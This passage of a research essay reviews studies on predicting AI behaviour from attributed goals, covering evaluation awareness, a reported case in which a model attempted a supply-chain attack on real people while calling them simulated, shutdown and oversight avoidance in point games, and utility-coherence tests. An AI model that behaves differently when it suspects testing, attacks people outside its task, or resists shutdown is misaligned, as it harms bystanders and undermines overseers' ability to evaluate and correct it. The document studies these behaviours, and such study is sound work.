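Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues' method instead takes the goal as given and uses it with the policy to infer the world model.

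The theorem assumes that the agent pursues whatever goals the tester supplies, so it doesn't reveal what the agent wants. Suppose the maze agent had learned to follow instructions such as "open two chests" or "collect five keys". A tester could extract an accurate model of the maze from it, including the fact that spare keys open nothing, and still not know whether it would go after spare keys when told only to play well. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards would also still apply.

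The extracted model could still help with the diagnosis. If the agent's choices show that it can tell useful keys from useless ones, a false belief about keys is a less likely explanation for the detours. But the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The recovered probabilities are also those of the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. To recover the agent's beliefs, we have to assume that it acts nearly optimally according to its own world model.

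The method also would not be enough to predict what the medical AI will do. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent can be optimal for every goal in its environment without knowing which of two things that change together causes the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. The direction of causation matters when a drug changes blood pressure directly, so an agent needs to know more to cope with a new environment than with a new goal.

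The theorem applies only to agents that succeed, so it avoids one weakness of representation theorems, which can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

### When the system suspects a test

Testers try to make their tests resemble real use, but a capable model may detect the difference. If a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, moving from testing to real use is a distribution shift, and adding more tests of the same kind won't remove it. Developers can also monitor a model in real use, typically by having another AI review its actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that this monitoring depends on are weakening.

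Bellot and colleagues' bound indicates how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could limit prediction. Under the bound, an observer can't rule out any decision in a new condition unless that condition held in more than half of the test cases. If a model suspects a test in 90% of test cases, the condition "the model does not suspect a test" held in only 10%, so the observer can't rule out any decision the model might make without that suspicion. This is a worst case. A model that mentions the possibility of a test may not believe it, may not care, or may have the same suspicion in real use.

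It matters how much the suspicion of being tested changes the model's behaviour, but there is little evidence about this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during each audit conversation, and a judge then scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. The score was high in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A high score is worrying because it means that the awareness seemed to affect a concrete choice. But as cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about how much better or worse the model behaved as a result.

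An experiment to find out whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour should vary the suspicion while keeping the scenario the same. Comparing conversations in which the model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't would not be enough, because the model is likely to be more suspicious of artificial or extreme scenarios, and these may affect its behaviour for other reasons.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (an attack through software its victims rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid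 justifications.

An observer who assumed the model was an ideal agent could charitably conclude that it had no wish to hurt anyone and was mistaken about who was real. This explanation predicts that the model will hold back whenever it believes its targets are real. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. The model's stated belief that its targets are simulated therefore doesn't explain the attacks very well, and may be an excuse produced along with the behaviour. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning says that the situation is simulated. That seems right, because a model that can convince itself that real people are simulated could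 do the same outside a test.

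## Whether language models' choices fit a stable utility function

An attributed goal can help predict new behaviour only if a system's choices are consistent. If a model chooses A over B and B over C, someone who thinks it wants A most will expect it to choose A over C. Since 2025, researchers have given language models thousands of such choices to test whether a single utility function fits their answers. The results disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers asked the questions and what they counted as coherent.

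### Five hundred outcomes in pairs

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to choose the pairs most likely to be informative. They tested 23 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

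They then fitted a random utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, a pet parrot has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. Dividing the difference of 0.6 by √0.36, which is also 0.6, gives Φ(1), so the language model should pick the kayak about 84% of the time.

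In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models' fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately, and these models came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

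Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense. Their fitted numbers suggest, for example, that GPT-4o is willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference if someone asks it directly.

### What the fitting can hide

Any language model's answers to a single question fit a random utility model perfectly, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. It then picks a token using the noisy-choice formula, with the logits in place of Q and 1 divided by a setting called temperature in place of β. Economists use the same formula for a person whose utility for each option is a fixed score plus a random disturbance. So even a network with random weights maximises a randomly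 varying utility on any one question, much as any policy maximises some utility function over whole histories. The fit is informative only if the same utilities also fit the model's answers to other questions.

Nothing in the formula prevents cycles across different pairs, so the low rate of cycles is a real finding. But averaging over the two orders removes one kind of inconsistency before the fitting starts. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was option A. Averaging turns this into a 50–50 split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They support this interpretation by showing that averaging makes the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better. They also found that GPT-4o always took the money when it was $10,000 and always took the car when the money was $1,000.

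Those answers would also fit a preferential gap, because a forced choice between two letters makes indifference and a gap look the same. An indifferent model should take the money once it rises to $3,100, while a model with a gap might still answer "A" at $3,100 and at $4,000.

Averaging over option order also gives a preference that may not match the model's choices in use. Suppose a model's logits include a bonus of 2 for whichever option is labelled A, and its preference for x over y is worth 1. The model then picks x 95% of the time when x is option A (a logit gap of 2 + 1 = 3), but picks y 73% of the time when y is option A (a gap of 2 − 1 = 1). Correcting for position recovers the preference of 1 for x, but a customer who lists y first will usually get y.

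### Choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster applied such a correction in most of their tests of twelve models. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Each question offered portfolios with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1 for GPT-4o and three others.

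The models did much worse on two other tests. When both options were the same portfolio, GPT-4o put more than 99% of its probability on one of the letters on average, instead of half on each. Buchanan and Foster note that this does no economic harm, since the portfolios are identical. Their other test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the original ones, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. The score is

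2 / (1 + k),

where k is the factor by which the odds change, so a model that ignores the extra option has k = 1 and scores 1. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which corresponds to a factor of about 15. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score of 0.503 corresponds to a factor of about 3, and the best score, 0.920 for the small Llama 3.1 model, to a factor of about 1.2. The order of the two original portfolios was fairly stable, but the strength of the preference was not.

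A simple utility function still described the choices quite well:

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to about 0.011 for Ministral 3. Take a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, so that R = 1,000, and a safer one with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, so that R = 125. Qwen 3 values them at 7.0 and 4.6 and picks the riskier one, while Ministral 3 values them at −1.0 and 3.6 and picks the safer one.

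In the open models, this function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the position-corrected logits. This is good evidence of a stable preference, but only over two numbers in one kind of question. A developer can also change this preference. Buchanan and Foster trained the small Llama model towards two chosen values of β, and its later choices closely matched the targets.

### Making an option better

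Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write weaker and stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. For instance, a statement about an illness might run from slight relief to a complete cure. They kept only the ladders whose steps another model, GPT-5.5, ranked in the intended order.

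They then compared every version with 30 rival statements, 20 times each. For each ladder and each rival statement, a curve shows how often the model picks the ladder's statement as that statement improves. A curve passes if it never falls. If a model picks slight relief over a tax cut but the tax cut over a complete cure, the curve fails.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. When choosing between two versions of the same statement, the models picked the stronger one 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which was better. The table shows the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning, and also gives the share of curves with a statistically significant trend.

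| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

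Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models, by as much as 33 percentage points. Larger models did not always do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models on the outputs of larger ones makes the small models more consistent. The results from three model sizes in one family show that coherence doesn't always grow with capability, but they are only weak evidence that it generally doesn't.

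The last two columns make the effect of reasoning harder to interpret. A flat curve never falls, so a model passes if it gives the same answer for all seven versions. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 passed on 80.1% of curves but showed a significant trend in only 58.0%, so at least 22% of its curves passed without one. Reasoning lowered the share of curves with a trend in all six models. Some of reasoning's apparent benefit may therefore come from answers that depend less on how good the option is. Flat curves can be rational, because the rival may be better than even the strongest version, but they provide little evidence about whether a model has a stable scale of value.

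The test is also harsh because one small dip is enough to fail a curve. GLM-4.5 without chat training passed on only 10.1% of curves, yet knowing how strong each version on a ladder was improved predictions of the model's choices for 99% of ladders. Its preference is therefore useful for forecasting even though it is inconsistent.

Pass rates were lowest for statements about religion and personal freedom and highest for those about life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. That is plausible, but the final set contained only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom.

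### Points against shutdown

Another test for a utility function is whether a model gives up one good to avoid a growing penalty. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested this with a game in which eight models chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The instructions were to maximise points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, at a level from 0 to 10. One version replaced the penalty for choosing 3 with free time for choosing 2. The eight models and six kinds of consequence made 48 combinations, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

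Mikaelson and colleagues looked for choices that changed steadily, or switched once, as the level rose. Choices changed gradually in one combination and switched at a sharp threshold in four. Claude 4.1 Opus, for example, gave up the 3 points as soon as there was any chance of deletion, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only when the chance reached 50%. Another 17 combinations showed a weak trade-off and 26 showed none. They conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

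These counts probably understate how coherent the models were. A model that takes the 3 points at every level shows no trade-off, but it is perfectly consistent and follows the instructions exactly. The top two categories also require the choices to move in only one direction across the levels. If a model has the same 90% chance of choosing 3 at two neighbouring levels and answers 50 times at each, the second count will be higher by chance about 43% of the time, which is enough to break the pattern. GPT-4o's choices under capability restrictions varied by 90 percentage points across the levels and differed greatly between low and high levels, but they counted as a weak trade-off because the change was irregular.

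The experimenters also tested whether the models avoided outcomes such as shutdown and human oversight only to earn points in later rounds. They told the models that this was the final round, so an agent that cared only about points would have no reason to avoid being shut down afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its behaviour. GPT-4o began to avoid oversight at a milder level than before (3.82 instead of 7.34), although oversight would make no difference to its points.

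GPT-5 seemed to fit the hypothesis better, since its aversion to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant in the final round, but this doesn't show that it was thinking about later rounds. This part of the study used only 10 answers per level instead of 50. With so few answers, even an aversion as strong as the original would narrowly have missed the usual threshold for significance.

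### Choices with work attached

The models in these experiments never faced the consequences of their answers, and Mikaelson and colleagues had no way to deliver the shutdowns or free time they described. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, such as sorting words alphabetically or writing metaphors. In the others, they chose between two questions to answer or two pieces of professional work.

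The models chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of the same length. They also tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This effect was 310 Elo points, meaning that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise equally attractive one only about 14% of the time. The models' strongest preference was usually for questions that invited the kind of writing they produce when they can write about anything.

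More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (a correlation of −0.67). Leaving out models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. For professional tasks, leaving them out weakened it to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because a cycle that comes from position bias is incoherent too. That is right for predicting what a model will choose from a given menu, but the weaker results matter more for judging whether more capable models have more consistent underlying values.

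In experiments on people, giving participants what they choose gives them a reason to choose what they really want. It gives a language model such a reason only if the model already cares which task it does. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining a preference as a disposition to choose. Their experiments are good evidence of such dispositions, but a desire would normally affect effort as well as choice. Someone who badly wants an assignment will usually work harder if good work earns it. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to get better work out of models by using their preferences as incentives and found no reliable effect. This counts against treating the preferences as motives, unless the models were already doing as well as they could.

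### What models endorse and what they choose

People's stated preferences often differ from the preferences their actions reveal, and language models show a similar gap. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that the size of this gap depends heavily on which answers a model is allowed to give. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness and privacy. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values mattered more. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each course of action favoured different values. They then ranked the values by each kind of preference and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order).

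When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, agreement varied widely. Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2. When models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, its score rose to about 0.7, and most other models' scores rose too. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the extra options removed comparisons in which the models had no firm preference. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models. Some models gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma, leaving too few clear choices for a reliable ranking.

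The rise to 0.7 shows that firm stated preferences can carry over to particular cases. It doesn't show that a developer can rely on a model's stated values in general, because a deployed model will also meet the cases that the neutral answers removed. Forcing an answer in those cases produces a ranking even if the model has none. Putting a model's own ranking of the values into its instructions didn't reliably close the gap between its stated values and its choices, and for Claude models it made agreement worse.

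The dilemmas were still descriptions, so "revealed" here means what a model chose in a detailed story. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier study for the same reason, since it had told models that they controlled a runaway trolley. A model that chooses to tell the truth in a story may behave differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

A model's choices may also depend on what it infers other people want. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment with invented currencies in which models were told that people had chosen 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. GPT-4o inferred every time that people preferred Tenits, although they might simply have picked the larger number. The models then strongly favoured options that paid in Tenits. The effect was nearly as large as in an earlier experiment where people did prefer one currency, and it shrank as copying people became more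 costly. A utility function fitted to these choices would give Tenits extra value, but it would predict well only when the models were told what people had chosen.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs and desires. They argue that the models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for having internal representations. Desires also require robust dispositions to act. They find some evidence of such dispositions, especially from games, but judge the data inconclusive.

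The later experiments suggest that the answer may differ between supposed desires. A desire should survive changes that have nothing to do with what the agent is supposed to want, such as which letter labels an option. It need not survive every change of wording, since people's preferences don't either. GPT-4o's preference for $10,000 over a car passes this test, but its choices between $3,000 and a car do not. A dislike of tedious work that appears across several kinds of task is a better candidate for a desire than a precise exchange rate between lives in different countries.

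### Errors with and without a direction

The experiments on preferences offer models a choice between things they might like. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look at mistakes instead. They ask whether a model that fails is consistently doing the wrong thing, as it might if it pursued the wrong goal, or whether it does something different each time. They give the same model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

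error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer. Variance measures how much the behaviour changes from one run to the next. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error.

The two imaginary models from earlier both cheat in 20% of runs. The first cheats in every run of the same five scenarios out of 25, and the second cheats in 20% of runs of every scenario. If a run scores 1 when the model cheats and 0 when it doesn't, the right answer is always 0. In the five scenarios where the first model cheats, its bias² is 1 and its variance is 0. Its average error over all 25 scenarios is 0.2, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second model's average score is 0.2 in every scenario, so its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Its error is also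 0.2, but its incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all well behind today's best models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, software repairs scored by which tests the code passed, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities instead of squared distances, and other versions gave similar results.

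Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These were also the harder questions, so the researchers split each model's attempts at each question by whether they used more or less reasoning than the median. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. On one question about disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

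Longer reasoning probably accompanies incoherence because a model reasons for longer when it is wavering between answers, rather than because reasoning causes incoherence. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, and Ajayi and colleagues found that turning reasoning on usually made choices more consistent. Combining several attempts at the same question also reduced incoherence, as one would expect if much of the error was random.

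As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though this last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of increasing size to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. As these networks grew, variance came to dominate their errors.

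They predict that advanced AI will sometimes misbehave unpredictably and cause something like industrial accidents, and that it is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They think this makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

The measure doesn't fully support that prediction. When behaviour is scored as right or wrong and the error rate is the same on every task, incoherence equals the success rate. A model that cheated in 1% of runs in every scenario would have an incoherence of 99%, compared with 80% for the model that cheats in 20%. A model can therefore become more incoherent by making fewer mistakes. This can't explain the results for longer reasoning, because accuracy was lower on the harder questions and similar between the two groups of attempts at the same question. But it does make a high score a poor sign of chaotic behaviour.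 The model that cheats in 20% of runs in every scenario may still be easier to predict than the one scored as perfectly coherent.

Bias doesn't mean that a system has the wrong goal either. The delivery robot makes the same mistake every time it starts in the left half of the corridor, so all of its error is bias, but the mistake comes from its short search rather than its goal.

Variance also doesn't show that a model lacks a goal. Suppose a model secretly favours one company's products. It might praise their price in one answer, praise their safety in another and point out a rival's faults in a third. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues measured variance by converting each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measuring how widely the lists were spread. The three answers would vary a good deal by this measure, even though they serve the same goal.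 To find such a goal, a researcher would have to check whether the answers all steer readers towards the same company's products.
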